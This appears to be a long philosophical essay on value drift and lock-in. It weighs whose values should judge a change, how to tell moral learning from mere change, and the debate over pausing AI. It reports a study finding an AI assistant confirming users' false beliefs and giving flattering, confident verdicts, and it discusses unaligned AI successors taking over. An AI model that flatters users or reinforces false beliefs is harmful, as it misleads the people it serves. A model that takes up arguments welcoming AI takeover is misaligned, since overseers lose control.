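The planners in Lewis's lectures have the power to choose values, which lets them decide what other people will want. People who correct a mistake use a different kind of control, the power to revise values that have turned out badly, including their own. A mother who could set her son's politics before his birth would be choosing his values. If she taught him her politics and he could argue with her later, he would keep the power to revise them.

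The power to choose is a much better way to keep values close. A generation that could copy its values exactly would achieve a retention of 1, but it would also pass on its mistakes. If the Romans had designed their descendants to approve of slavery, those descendants would not have thought anything needed correcting.

The power to revise avoids Lewis's objection if each later generation has it too. A formal right is not enough, because a population designed to love its constitution could have a simple procedure for amending it and never want to use it. Successors have a real ability to revise only if their makers leave the successors' values partly undetermined, which means accepting that some successors will reject what their makers cared about. This is a real drawback, and someone who minds every departure from present values will not want to accept it.

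People can also use their power to revise values to end that power, as when voters elect a party that then abolishes elections. A society can guard against this by making a few rules very hard to change, such as a ban on irreversible alterations to anyone's values. Such rules are themselves a small lock-in, and MacAskill warns that even a commitment to minimal moral norms could grow into a much more thorough one. Someone would also have to enforce the ban against rivals who gained an advantage by breaking it, and the enforcers would have some of the power that Lewis feared. The ability to revise values therefore reduces the danger of control but doesn't remove it, and much depends on whether people revise them by legitimate means such as open argument.

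How long revision remains possible also matters. Suppose again that 40% of influence loses its values, and that people reverse half of the remaining loss each decade. The loss falls to 20% after ten years and 10% after twenty. If somebody locks in the prevailing values after ten years, the lasting loss is 20%, but if the lock-in happens at the same time as the original change, the lasting loss is the full 40%.

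## Whose values serve as the measure

Imagine that the new holders of power must decide what to do with a wild forest. They can leave it alone, manage it so that fewer animals starve, or clear it and build data centres that run a great many happy digital minds. Their scores for these outcomes might compare with other people's like this:

| Outcome | Typical person now | Total utilitarian | New holders |
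|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the forest wild | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Manage it for the animals | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Replace it with digital minds | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The new holders' scores have a correlation of about −0.99 with the typical person's and about 0.99 with the utilitarian's. So whether the new values are close to "current values" depends on whose current values one means.

The forest example comes from *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where Barnett observed that most people want habitats to stay natural, while a total utilitarian might alter them to help the animals or put the land to a use that creates more happiness. Total utilitarians also want more happy people, but Barnett knew of no country that had responded to falling birth rates by proposing to force people to have children or to let parents sell their children's labour. These differences were the basis of his objection to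 Shah that a change can overturn the values of existing humans without being bad by a cosmopolitan utilitarian standard.

Shah meant his own values. He works on alignment because he expects a world with aligned AI to reflect them better, though he is unsure what they are and they may not be utilitarian. Barnett found it hard to say what would be good by values that Shah had not described. That complaint is fair, but Shah can expect one world to reflect his values better than another without knowing exactly what they are, just as a man who hasn't decided how to vote can expect his sister to vote more like him than a stranger would.

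### The forest by four measures

People who judge a change in values have at least four measures to choose from, and they give different answers about clearing the forest for digital minds:

| Measure | Is clearing the forest good or bad? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own values | Bad to a birdwatcher, good to a utilitarian | A different judge |
| The values of people now alive | Bad, if most of them want wild nature preserved | A different way of combining their preferences |
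| What those people would value after reflection | Unknown | What they learn and how they reason |
| Total utilitarianism | Good, if the digital minds are happy enough | Evidence that the minds are unconscious |

The judge's own values are the easiest to apply, because the judge already has them, but a judgment based on them won't persuade people who hold different values. For example, the birdwatcher and the utilitarian could disagree about the forest even if they agreed about every fact.

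Using the values of everyone alive seems fairer, but people disagree, so somebody has to choose how to combine their preferences. Suppose a third of the population loves the forest and the rest would slightly prefer cheaper computing. They would clear the forest if they decided by majority vote, but might keep it if they added up the strength of everyone's preferences. This measure also judges all later times by the values people hold at one date, so a generation that enjoyed bear-baiting would have had to count the end of it as a loss.

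One possible way around this is to use the values people would hold after reflection. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would serve what he really wants. Yudkowsky intended the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

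It is hard to predict how reflection would change people's preferences about the forest. People who love wild nature may be picturing adult deer and songbirds. In a stable population, a frog that lays a thousand eggs has about two offspring that live to breed, and most of the others die very young. After thinking hard about this, some people would want to intervene and others would still prefer the forest wild. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Greenblatt predicted that some people and AI systems would reconsider how to use resources as they grew smarter or got advice from smarter minds. He expected human preferences to change far more in the next ten million years than in the last two thousand. If he is right, the forest's popularity today is poor evidence of what people would want after reflection.

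The main difficulty with this measure is that long reflection may take people further apart, like Forethought's two walkers. If people's reflective wishes agree on very little, Yudkowsky's proposal gives little guidance. One also has to decide whose reflection counts. A forum participant trying to answer a survey about the value of the future didn't know whether to use his own extrapolated wishes or an average of everyone's.

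An impartial standard does not favour one date or species, but there are several such standards. Some utilitarians count only experiences, while others count satisfied preferences. A commenter on Barnett's post proposed valuing created complexity, which could include art with no economic or military use. By that standard, a rainforest might be worth more than a building full of identical blissful minds. In the discussion of *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a LessWrong post, one person wondered whether even concern for "all sentient beings" was still too human-centred.

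Anyone who adopts an impartial standard also does so because of values they already have. Barnett has said he thinks of morality mostly as an expression of his own preferences about the world. On that view, a utilitarian who welcomes the data centres is also judging by personal values, though impartial ones, and can't point to any mistake made by a birdwatcher who doesn't share them. Utilitarians who believe in objective moral facts would disagree, but they would then need to give the birdwatcher an argument that their standard is correct.

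### Protecting the living or spreading one's values

Barnett and Shah disagree about how to respond to drift because they use these different measures. Suppose that 1% of people now share Shah's values. If the present generation stayed alive and in power forever without changing its mind, that share would stay at 1%. Now suppose that new generations would keep only 60% of present values overall, but that Shah and his allies could persuade 3% of the people in them. Replacing the present generation would then triple the share of people with Shah's values, so it would be a gain judged by his values but a large loss judged by the values of people now alive.

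Shah compared Barnett's advice to the work of people building the effective altruism movement. He thought it would be "pretty wild" if they decided the best way to build it was to stop the current generation from dying. He accepted that someone wanting to further the current generation's values should probably focus on preserving that generation.

Even for someone with that aim, keeping people alive is an unreliable way to preserve their values. If a woman lived to be 300, her values might end up further from those she held at thirty than her daughter's were. And if she had lost all her influence by then, her survival would not help keep her values in power.

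Barnett's better reason to protect the living is that he cares about them as individuals. He has said he feels much more loyalty to the humans who exist now than to the human species with all its possible descendants. He invented the word "shumanity" for the set of humans currently alive. Shumanity will be gone when they have all died of old age, even though humanity will still exist. He considers that a major loss, only partly made up for by the people who come afterwards. This is a reason to cure ageing whether or not anyone's values drift, but it no longer shows that someone who fears drift should want to keep everyone alive.

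### The nobleman and his later self

People who judge by their own values also have to say whether they mean the values they hold now or those they hold at another time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he changes his mind and asks her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later self.

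If the middle-aged nobleman does ask, his wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there to do it. Parfit used the case to show how we can think of one life as containing successive selves. The case also supports using present ideals as the measure, since the young man has no reason to help a future self whose aims he despises. Citizens do something similar when they put a ban on torture into a constitution in case they are one day frightened enough to want it lifted.

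However, the case looks very different if the ideals are reversed. A young nobleman who believes in serfdom might fear that age will soften him and make his wife promise never to let him free his serfs. By his present values, he has just as good a reason to bind himself as the socialist does. Readers who sympathise only with the socialist are judging both men by their own values, so their sympathy doesn't show that a person's earlier ideals have special authority. The socialist's promise would also hold him to his plan even if he later learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year.

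A generation that tried to bind its successors would need an even stronger justification than the nobleman does. He is at least giving away his own future inheritance, whereas later people have never agreed to be bound by their grandparents' ideals.

### Duties to descendants with other ideals

In *Obligations to Future Generations*, the philosopher Martin Golding (1972) argued that our duties to future people depend on whether they belong to our moral community. Roughly, they belong if our conception of the good life applies to them, so that what is good for us is also good for them. Because we know little about how people will live in the distant future or whether they will share our ideals, Golding thought that the more remote a generation is, the less likely we are to have a duty to promote its good. He suggested that our duty to very distant people, if we have one, may be a duty not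 to plan for them.

Hanson raised a similar question in the *Future Generations* episode of Minds Almost Meeting. He imagined a family that has run a grocery for ten generations until the children decide to write software instead. Some parents in the past would have disowned them. That seems petty, but Hanson thought most parents could imagine some change that would make them reject their children, such as the children becoming committed Nazis. Some readers reacted the same way to *The Age of Em*, his book about a future society of uploaded minds. They disliked these descendants so much that they would rather everything ended. Callard once told her five-year-old son that acting was not a worthwhile way to spend a life, and he asked whether she would stop loving him if he became an actor.

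Golding's account explains why people might work hard for successors who will continue what they care about but feel little duty to those who won't. Callard drew a related distinction between benefiting strangers whose happiness has nothing to do with our own and pursuing a good together with others, as a family does on a holiday that everyone enjoys. If we share a pursuit with future people, their achievements are partly ours.

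The strongest objection is that future people will have needs whatever their ideals. A company that buries leaking poison under the site of a future village wrongs the villagers even if they despise everything its directors valued. Golding could reply that he was discussing a duty to promote people's good, which goes beyond a duty not to poison them. But his condition also seems to reward the wrong behaviour. Engineers who designed people with very strange ideals would owe them less help than if they had designed people like themselves, even though the engineers gave them those ideals.

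### Valuable things that already exist

The measures so far compare outcomes by their total worth. G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who worried that he held his beliefs because he had gone to Oxford, argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* that this leaves out a reason we have to keep valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with something somewhat better. If a town demolished its medieval church to build a slightly finer one, it would lose something, and its citizens could reasonably regret the loss. Somebody who only wants to maximise value cares how much beauty there is, but not whether it is in the old church or the new one.

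Cohen claimed only that existing things have extra weight because they exist. He did not think they should always survive, and he did not want to conserve injustice. His view supports keeping the forest in some cases where a total utilitarian would clear it. It can also explain why a person might resist a change in values after which nobody would love forests, even if the newcomers would love something equally good.

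This reasoning can justify slowing a change, but it can't show which direction would be better. Once the data centres have replaced the forest, their inhabitants are existing things of value, and Cohen's principle counts against removing them to replant the trees. Applying the principle also requires a prior judgement about what is valuable. A slaveholder might want to conserve the plantation society he grew up in. Cohen would deny that this society has value worth protecting, but he would need some other measure to show that the slaveholder is wrong.

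A harder problem is that keeping existing things can deprive people of what they would have gained from the replacement. If the church stands on the only suitable site for a hospital, keeping it because it is old leaves patients without one. Cohen could say that the church's extra weight is too small to decide this case. But he gave no general rule for how large that weight is, and a total utilitarian will say that it should be zero.

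### When would an unaligned successor be good?

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished whether an AI system is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count morally, from whether it would be a good successor, one that people should be content to see take over the future. Barnett's critics and supporters often conflate these questions. A cruel child, for example, is a moral patient, but that doesn't make him fit to run a country.

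Christiano disagreed with people who would be happy for our AI descendants whatever those descendants chose to do. In a passage that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes, he suspected that these people were thinking of AI systems as children, when it would be just as accurate to think of them as corporations. His example was an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the universe pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. Barnett replied that his sympathy for AIs came from thinking about the systems engineers are likely to build, and that even a profit-maximiser could be conscious and enjoy its success.

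Barnett's reply shows that the profit-maximiser might be a moral patient. Whether that makes it a good successor depends on the values used to judge it. If all that matters is that beings satisfy their preferences, a universe of contented profit-maximisers could be excellent. But most people alive today would consider it an appalling waste, and so would a utilitarian who thought the same resources could support much happier minds.

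Christiano thought some unaligned successors might still be good. He considered letting a civilisation evolve inside a computer simulation, in something like the way people did, and then handing the world over to its members. Part of his argument was that civilisations unsure of surviving their own inventions might all do better if each were willing to pass control to others that would do the same. He saw such a handover as a fallback in case alignment proved too difficult, and he still spent most of his effort on alignment.

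One commenter on Christiano's post objected that if you trust the simulated civilisation because its values resemble yours, you are trusting it because it is aligned. This is partly a dispute about the word "aligned", which Christiano used for a system that tries to do what its operators want. A successor could ignore its operators' wishes and still pursue aims they would admire. But the commenter was right that much of the reason for trusting the civilisation is still that it shares our values. A faithful simulation of evolution might also include famines and predators, and the suffering they caused might be real, which a utilitarian could not ignore.

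### Is the case for delaying AI utilitarian?

In 2025 Barnett used the same distinction between measures to criticise the usual argument for delaying advanced AI. As he reconstructed it, the argument has two premises. The first is Bostrom's claim that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe, even slightly, is worth far more than reaching a good future sooner. The second is that a delay would lower the risk from AI by giving researchers more time. Barnett objected that Bostrom's claim fits an asteroid much better than an AI takeover, because an asteroid could leave no civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced humans might build one with as much happiness. He concluded that people who treat the two cases alike are relying on a preference for the human species.

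He did not deny that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay, for example by arguing that AI systems would be unconscious or would suffer terribly. He complained that advocates of delay seldom made such a case in detail. This could be true even if delay is a good idea.

Several people replied that AI systems would probably care about different things from us, which would make the universe worse by our standards. Barnett asked whether this meant his own standards, the present generation's or those of humanity over all time. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. The substitution works against someone who claims to be impartial, but not against one commenter who openly said he valued the continuation of human civilisation for its own sake, a view he could hold consistently.

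Another commenter argued for delay on utilitarian grounds: if nobody knows whether AI systems would have good aims, we should find out before they replace us, because a takeover may be impossible to reverse. Somebody had similarly argued under Barnett's earlier post that humans who keep control can still decide later to hand the universe to other minds. Barnett answered that delay isn't neutral either, since it makes a future governed by human preferences more likely, and those preferences may be worse by utilitarian standards. Greenblatt explained that keeping humans in control preserves the option of a later handover only if the humans who hold power will see things roughly as you do and choose reasonably. Their freedom to choose has little value to a utilitarian who expects them to spend everything on luxuries. The best utilitarian reply to Barnett seems to be that they might listen to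 evidence, which would be a good reason to wait.

A different reply relied on the preferences of people who already exist. Most of them want humanity to continue, while unbuilt AI systems have no preferences to frustrate. If a couple would rather have a baby than a robot, they do the robot no wrong by not building it. But another participant pointed out that either future will contain beings with preferences, so someone who cares about frustrated preferences still has to compare how many each future would contain.

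Barnett doubted that the wish for humanity to continue is very strong, because people spend most of their income on themselves and their children and save little for distant generations. His critic replied that saving money has never had much effect on whether humanity survives, so people's savings are a poor guide to how much they care. The critic seems right. In Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson described weak evidence that the wish is stronger than Barnett thought. He had asked people to compare a civilisation of a billion people that lasts ten generations with one of a million people that lasts 10,000. Both contain ten billion lives, but people clearly preferred the longer one.

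Barnett also offered a calculation for those who care only about people now alive. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would then save about 82 million people on average. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause, or 680 million in all, which is 8.3% of the world's population. If advanced AI could have saved them, the pause would lead to about eight times as many deaths as it prevented. His critic accepted that, by this measure, a pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about one percentage point for each year it lasts, but he expected it to lower the risk by more. The calculation assumes that AI would prevent every death, starting in the first year. If AI prevented only a tenth of them, the pause would prevent slightly more deaths than it led to.

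One commenter, whose reply fit none of the four measures, argued that people alive today have inherited obligations as well as benefits from the past, and also have obligations to the future. On this view, the present generation has no right to trade away its successors' influence, even for great benefits to itself. The commenter thought that these obligations grow much weaker for very distant generations, because we borrow little from them and hardly coordinate with them. Golding's limit is similar, but it rests on doubt about distant generations' ideals rather than on a lack of dealings with them.

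## Telling moral learning from mere change

In 1700 the Boston judge Samuel Sewall published a pamphlet against slavery. John Saffin, a merchant who owned slaves, replied the next year that God had set some people above others. If Saffin could have foreseen what Bostonians would come to think about race, rank and liberty, he would have seen that their values hardly correlated with his. Judged by that low correlation, the change should have worried him very much, yet most people today think it was a great improvement.

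Low correlation is therefore compatible with moral learning, a change in values that corrects a mistake. But Shah's imagined lovers of war would also have values that correlate poorly with ours, and they too would probably call their rise progress.

### Why the past seems to approach us

History would look much like moral progress even if values had moved at random. So although people have turned against slavery, torture and wars of conquest over the centuries, and later values seem better than earlier ones, this pattern is weak evidence of moral learning.

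In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a culture's values as positions on 26 scales from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these positions shift at random, while on the Arc of History Theory they tend to move, slowly and with setbacks, towards the morally correct values.

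Suppose the Random Walk Theory is true and each number goes up or down by 0.1 every 25 years, with equal probability. Ignore the limits at −1 and +1. After n steps, the expected squared change on one scale is n × 0.1², so over all 26 scales:

expected squared distance = 26 × 0.01 × n = 0.26n

The formula is the same whether one counts the steps backwards or forwards from today:

| Year | Steps from 2025 | Expected squared distance from the values of 2025 |
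|---|---|---|
| 1625 | 16 | 4.16 |
| 1825 | 8 | 2.08 |
| 1925 | 4 | 1.04 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| 2125 | 4 | 1.04 |
| 2225 | 8 | 2.08 |
| 2425 | 16 | 4.16 |

Someone looking back from 2025 would see four centuries of improvement, and if they could look ahead, they would see decline begin immediately. 2025 isn't special, because someone in 1825 would have seen improvement up to 1825 and decline after it, with our values as far from theirs as those of 1625.

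*Value evolution*, a LessWrong post, challenges readers to describe a history that would have led us to think people hundreds of years ago had better values than people today. This is hard because we would judge any history by the values it gave us.

A fairer test avoids using today's values as the standard. If values followed a random walk, their expected squared distance from the starting point would double when the time doubled, whereas steady movement in one direction would quadruple it. Schwitzgebel suggests surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia to see whether they move in the same direction and whether societies seldom abandon certain values once they have adopted them. He admits this would be hard to do well.

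Even a clear trend would not prove moral learning. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's post described a random walk with momentum, in which a movement that starts by chance tends to keep going. Schwitzgebel replied that comparing cultures might expose this, since their chance movements should go in different directions. Another commenter pointed out that large groups whose members cooperate tend to outcompete smaller ones. Moral concern could then spread from clans to tribes, nations and finally all of humanity because it helps groups win, whether or not it is correct.

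Better lives do not prove better values either. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) lists declines in absolute poverty, violence, famine and child mortality, but says that showing moral progress takes a lot more work. For example, fewer children may die because doctors have vaccines, even if parents love their children no more than they used to.

### Is the liberal trend evidence of moral truth?

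The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks history shows real learning. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Testing Moral Progress*, he observes that attitudes to war, slavery, women's suffrage, torture, execution and colonisation have all become more liberal. He says this has gone on for millennia and affected nearly every society, and concludes, "This is not a random walk." He argues that if there are moral truths that people can partly discover, we should expect different societies' beliefs to converge slowly.

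Hanson objects that rational learning would not look like this. If you expect to think better of a colleague next month, you should think better of her now. A rational learner's opinions therefore have no trend that the learner could predict, so the steadiness that impresses Huemer counts against his explanation. Hanson adds that people should learn from the moral beliefs of other societies, so learning can't explain much of the difference between countries at any one time. He also doubts that there has been convergence, since all societies can move in the same direction and stay just as far apart.

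The argument about trends assumes that people are more rational than they are. A slaveholder has a financial reason to ignore good arguments, and if he resists them until he dies, his society's views may change slowly and in a predictable direction. Hanson's other explanation is harder to answer. Like Inglehart, he thinks societies become more liberal as they get richer, and he adds that unusual jumps in a nation's wealth come with unusual jumps in liberal values. Within a nation, though, people with these values are not richer on average, so the cause would have to be the society's wealth rather than the individual's.

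Wealth and learning could both play a part. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that human morality responds to threats. Disease, scarcity and hostile neighbours make people wary of outsiders, while people in safer conditions can extend their concern to strangers. Wealth might then remove fears that had kept people from following good arguments. Buchanan and Powell count this wider concern as one kind of moral progress, and giving up baseless prohibitions, such as the old ban on lending money at interest, as another.

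On Buchanan and Powell's account, progress can reverse if the threats return, or if a demagogue persuades people that they have. On the teleological accounts described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, by contrast, history has a goal of its own and progress towards freedom is inevitable. Someone who believed that would have little reason to fear a new process that produces values, but someone who accepted Buchanan and Powell's account would want to know what conditions the process creates.

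Still, explaining why safe people become more inclusive doesn't show that they are right to do so. Saffin could have replied that comfort makes people forget the order God intended.

### Looking at how values changed

One way to avoid assuming the answer is to ask how a change came about rather than whether its result is good. Nora Ammann takes this approach in her 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, which distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can come to power properly or improperly regardless of its policies.

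Better information is one sign of learning. Some defenders of slavery believed that slaves were better off than they would be in freedom, and anyone who dropped this belief after reading former slaves' accounts had corrected a mistake. But facts don't settle every case. Before the American Civil War, some white Southerners who owned no slaves supported slavery because it gave them a higher rank than any black person, and they were not mistaken about the rank. True information can also mislead. A newspaper that reports every theft by an immigrant and none by anyone else can turn its readers against immigrants, even if every report is accurate.

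Sewall's pamphlet passes a different test, because it gave reasons that Saffin could recognise. Both men accepted the authority of the Bible, and Sewall pointed out that in it everyone descends from Adam and stealing a person is punishable by death. Saffin could have changed his mind about slavery without first adopting a value he didn't already hold. But bad changes can pass this test too. A demagogue can start from people's love for their children and argue that they must drive out their neighbours. Some good changes also fail it. A nobleman in 1200 might have seen no reason to let peasants vote.

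Ammann is mainly concerned with manipulation. In an essay on the same subject, she imagines Daniel, who finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He goes to concerts for weeks until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that reveres it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, so the process must be what makes Elsa's case worse. Ammann tentatively answers that Daniel directed the change himself and could have stopped at any time. She finds it harder to classify Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation algorithm keeps offering videos about it.

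This criterion is less helpful with small children, who don't choose their parents' lessons and have little chance to decline them. Ammann has said she wants to test her account on parenting. Freedom from manipulation also doesn't guarantee a good result, because Daniel could have explored a racist ideology just as freely. Ammann accepts that her criterion would sometimes forbid good changes. It would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process legitimate for each person it changed.

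The workshop paper also says that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes. They could do so without anyone intending it. For example, someone who reads job applications for a firm may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm should value a quality nobody had thought to include in its list of criteria. If an AI system rejects everyone who doesn't match the list, the firm will never make that discovery.

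When people who have had no contact reach the same moral view, they are at least not copying one another's mistake. The Chinese state of Qin banned the killing of attendants at rulers' funerals in 384 BC, and the Roman Senate banned human sacrifice in 97 BC, apparently without any influence between them. But societies on several continents also took up slavery independently, because it benefited the people in charge. Agreement is good evidence of learning only if profit or some other shared pressure would not have produced it anyway.

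A final test is whether people endorse the change later. A gambler who gives up betting because his sister nags him may be grateful to her ten years later, which suggests she was helping him towards something he valued. But Elsa will also say she is glad to love jazz, and she will say it because of the cult. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she still gave it after a year away from the cult, among friends who could argue with her.

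Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* raises a further problem, using the example of someone who expects parenthood to change their values. Suppose a woman would be glad of her choice either way, because she would treasure family life as a mother and her freedom without children. Her later endorsement therefore couldn't help her decide.

Because these criteria fail in different cases, a change that meets all of them is more likely to be learning than a change that meets only one. Few large changes meet them all. Many people turned against slavery for reasons they recognised, but the American South gave it up after losing a war, and Britain used its navy to press other countries to end the slave trade. The worldwide agreement that followed was therefore only partly independent.

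### Moral learning in conversations with AI

Researchers have tried to separate learning from distortion in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models classify and summarise the conversations.

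They looked separately for conversations that could distort a user's values and for evidence that this had happened. They saw potential for distortion when a user handed moral judgements to the assistant, for example by repeatedly asking whether she was a good person. They counted actual distortion only when a conversation showed that the user had adopted a value from the assistant and later regretted or disowned it because the assistant had influenced her. If a user reflected on the assistant's view and came to feel that it expressed her own values, they treated this as genuine moral learning, even if she had changed her position. They also did not count it as distortion when a user revised a moral view after the assistant corrected a factual error.

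They applied similar categories to beliefs about reality and to actions:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Evidence of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The potential for distortion was much more common in some subjects than in others. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind. Users typically asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong. The assistant gave confident verdicts, such as that a partner was "toxic", and users rarely pushed back.

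Sharma and colleagues found no distorted value judgements, but this is only mildly reassuring. They examined each conversation on its own, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a new view a month later or never mentioned the regret to Claude. More seriously, if the assistant had changed a user's values so thoroughly that she felt no regret, they would not have counted her as a case of distortion, just as Elsa's love of jazz would pass a test of endorsement.

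The findings about beliefs suggest that this gap matters. Most users who adopted false beliefs that the assistant confirmed, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, kept believing them. The classifier could still count these cases because the beliefs were false or unfounded. Values had no similar check, so the classifier had to rely on regret.

Users' approval was not a good guide either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

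The rates are rough and may not apply to other assistants. More than 95% of the AI classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The classification also left out conversations in which the assistant merely agreed with a user's own moral judgements. That makes sense for finding values foreign to the user, but it misses flattery, which can strengthen a prejudice that the user might otherwise have outgrown.

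### Do our present values track moral truth?

These ways of identifying learning mostly treat people's earlier values, or their later reflection on them, as a sound place to start. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge this.

The philosopher Sharon Street published a version of this argument in 2006, which Dale and Saad summarise. Street argues that natural selection strongly shaped our values, and that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors have more children, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths.

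If Street is right, people can't object to a new process that produces values merely because it has no connection with moral truth, since the process that produced their own values has the same defect. Training might reward an AI system for pleasing its users, and evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants. Neither reward requires anyone to be right about morality.

Some debunking arguments apply only to particular values. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not for universal benevolence. Someone who agrees with them might welcome a process that made people less selfish, even if the new values correlated poorly with present ones.

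Dale and Saad also consider a much more ambitious argument that all our values are mistaken and we have no way to correct them. Resolving to follow whichever moral theory is true would not help, because the judgement that we should do so would also be suspect. They think such global arguments are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so many beliefs at once.

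Moral realists think that basic moral facts hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. One of their replies is that people can reason their way past what evolution gave them. People discovered calculus even though their ancestors didn't need it to survive, and they may have discovered moral truths in a similar way. On this view, a new process is worrying mainly if it produces beings who can't reason well about morality or won't act on their conclusions. Beings who reason better than we do might even be an improvement. But moral reasoning needs premises, and if evolution distorted all of them, careful reasoning may only make the errors more consistent.

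Other realists argue that evolution favoured survival and survival is generally good, so our values should be at least roughly right. This gives them more reason to worry about a process in which nobody's survival or welfare affects which values prevail. But they rely on the judgement that survival is good, which is one of the judgements Street wants them to defend.

Huemer's appeal to history is also a reply to debunking, because evolution doesn't seem to explain why people became more liberal so quickly. If moral truth was the cause, other intelligent beings might come to recognise it too, and a new process that changed values would be less alarming. The strength of this reply depends on his case against Hanson's view that people became more liberal because they became richer.

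Street herself rejects realism and defends a form of constructivism, on which moral facts are whatever results from applying a certain procedure to the attitudes of actual moral judges. On this view, it is no coincidence that people's values are connected with moral truth. Dale and Saad draw a comparison with etiquette, which nobody tries to debunk by pointing out that a different history would have given us different table manners.

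If constructivism is true, a new process is less likely to produce beings who are mistaken about what is right for them, since their own attitudes would help determine it. But our descendants could be right by their own standards and still destroy nearly everything that matters by ours, so an anti-realist still has to ask how closely the new values would agree with the ones she would hold after reflection.

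An anti-realist can still believe in moral learning, because people can discover that they have misunderstood what their own values imply. If Saffin's religion condemned slavery, he was wrong by his own standards, and Sewall could have taught him something. But on this view, a slaveholder whose values were consistent and who knew all the facts would have had nothing to learn. Abolitionists could have opposed and even defeated him, but they couldn't have said that he had overlooked a moral truth.

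## Comparing a change with what would happen otherwise

A mother turns down a job in another town because the move would change her daughter's accent. But if they stay, the girl will go to secondary school, make new friends and probably sound different in five years anyway. The mother has compared how her daughter would sound after the move with how she sounds today, when she should have compared it with how she would sound later if they stayed. People who judge a change in the world's values can easily make the same mistake.

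### What "all else equal" leaves open

Shah argues that a redraw looks bad to people who already hold values. This gives them a reason against it, much as pain is a reason against an operation, though people still have surgery for a burst appendix. The argument doesn't establish how strongly to prefer one option, or what to do when the options also differ in other ways.

With large changes in values, they nearly always do:

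- People now alive may benefit. A woman might put up with grandchildren whose values she finds strange if the technology that produced them also cured her cancer.
- Delay has costs. A cure that comes ten years late doesn't help the people who died waiting for it.
- Preventing change can be dangerous. One forum participant thought the cure for value drift might be worse than the disease if it took a permanent, very strict worldwide regime to stop cultural, biological and artificial evolution.
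- Some changes are easier to undo than others. A country can bring back an old school syllabus in a year or two, but it can't easily bring back a language after the last speakers have died.

### Weak reasons and the case for a pause

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett found "only weak reasons" to think that aligned AI would do more than unaligned AI to fill the universe with happy beings. He told Shah that he sympathizes with both utilitarianism and the view that people now alive matter. He therefore gives the weak utilitarian reason for pausing AI development less weight than the strong reason against it, which is that a pause would be bad for people now alive.

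Barnett compared the risk from AI to driving. Most people are happy to use cars, although the lifetime chance of dying in one is above 1%, and he expects AI to bring much larger benefits than cars. The comparison is imperfect because an AI disaster could kill everyone, including people who chose not to use AI, while a car crash kills only a few people. To the objection that longer lives are too speculative to justify such a risk, Barnett replied that a machine too weak to extend human life would also be too weak to wipe people out. But killing people may well be easier than curing ageing, so dangerous systems could arrive first.

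Barnett allowed one exception, that a pause could benefit people now alive if it were brief and made AI much safer, though he doubted that it would. He has also said that society tends to regulate technology too heavily, so campaigning for more rules would probably push regulation further past the best level.

Shah shared Barnett's uncertainty about alignment work but denied that this uncertainty counts against slowing AI down. He accused Barnett of a motte-and-bailey, which means arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when someone objects. Shah would have agreed if Barnett had only reminded readers that alignment work might do harm. Barnett answered that he meant more than that, and put the chance that alignment work is negative from a utilitarian standpoint above 30% and perhaps above 40%. He also said that Shah had overlooked his argument about people now alive, and that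 the last step of his argument, weighing the two moral views, expressed his own values.

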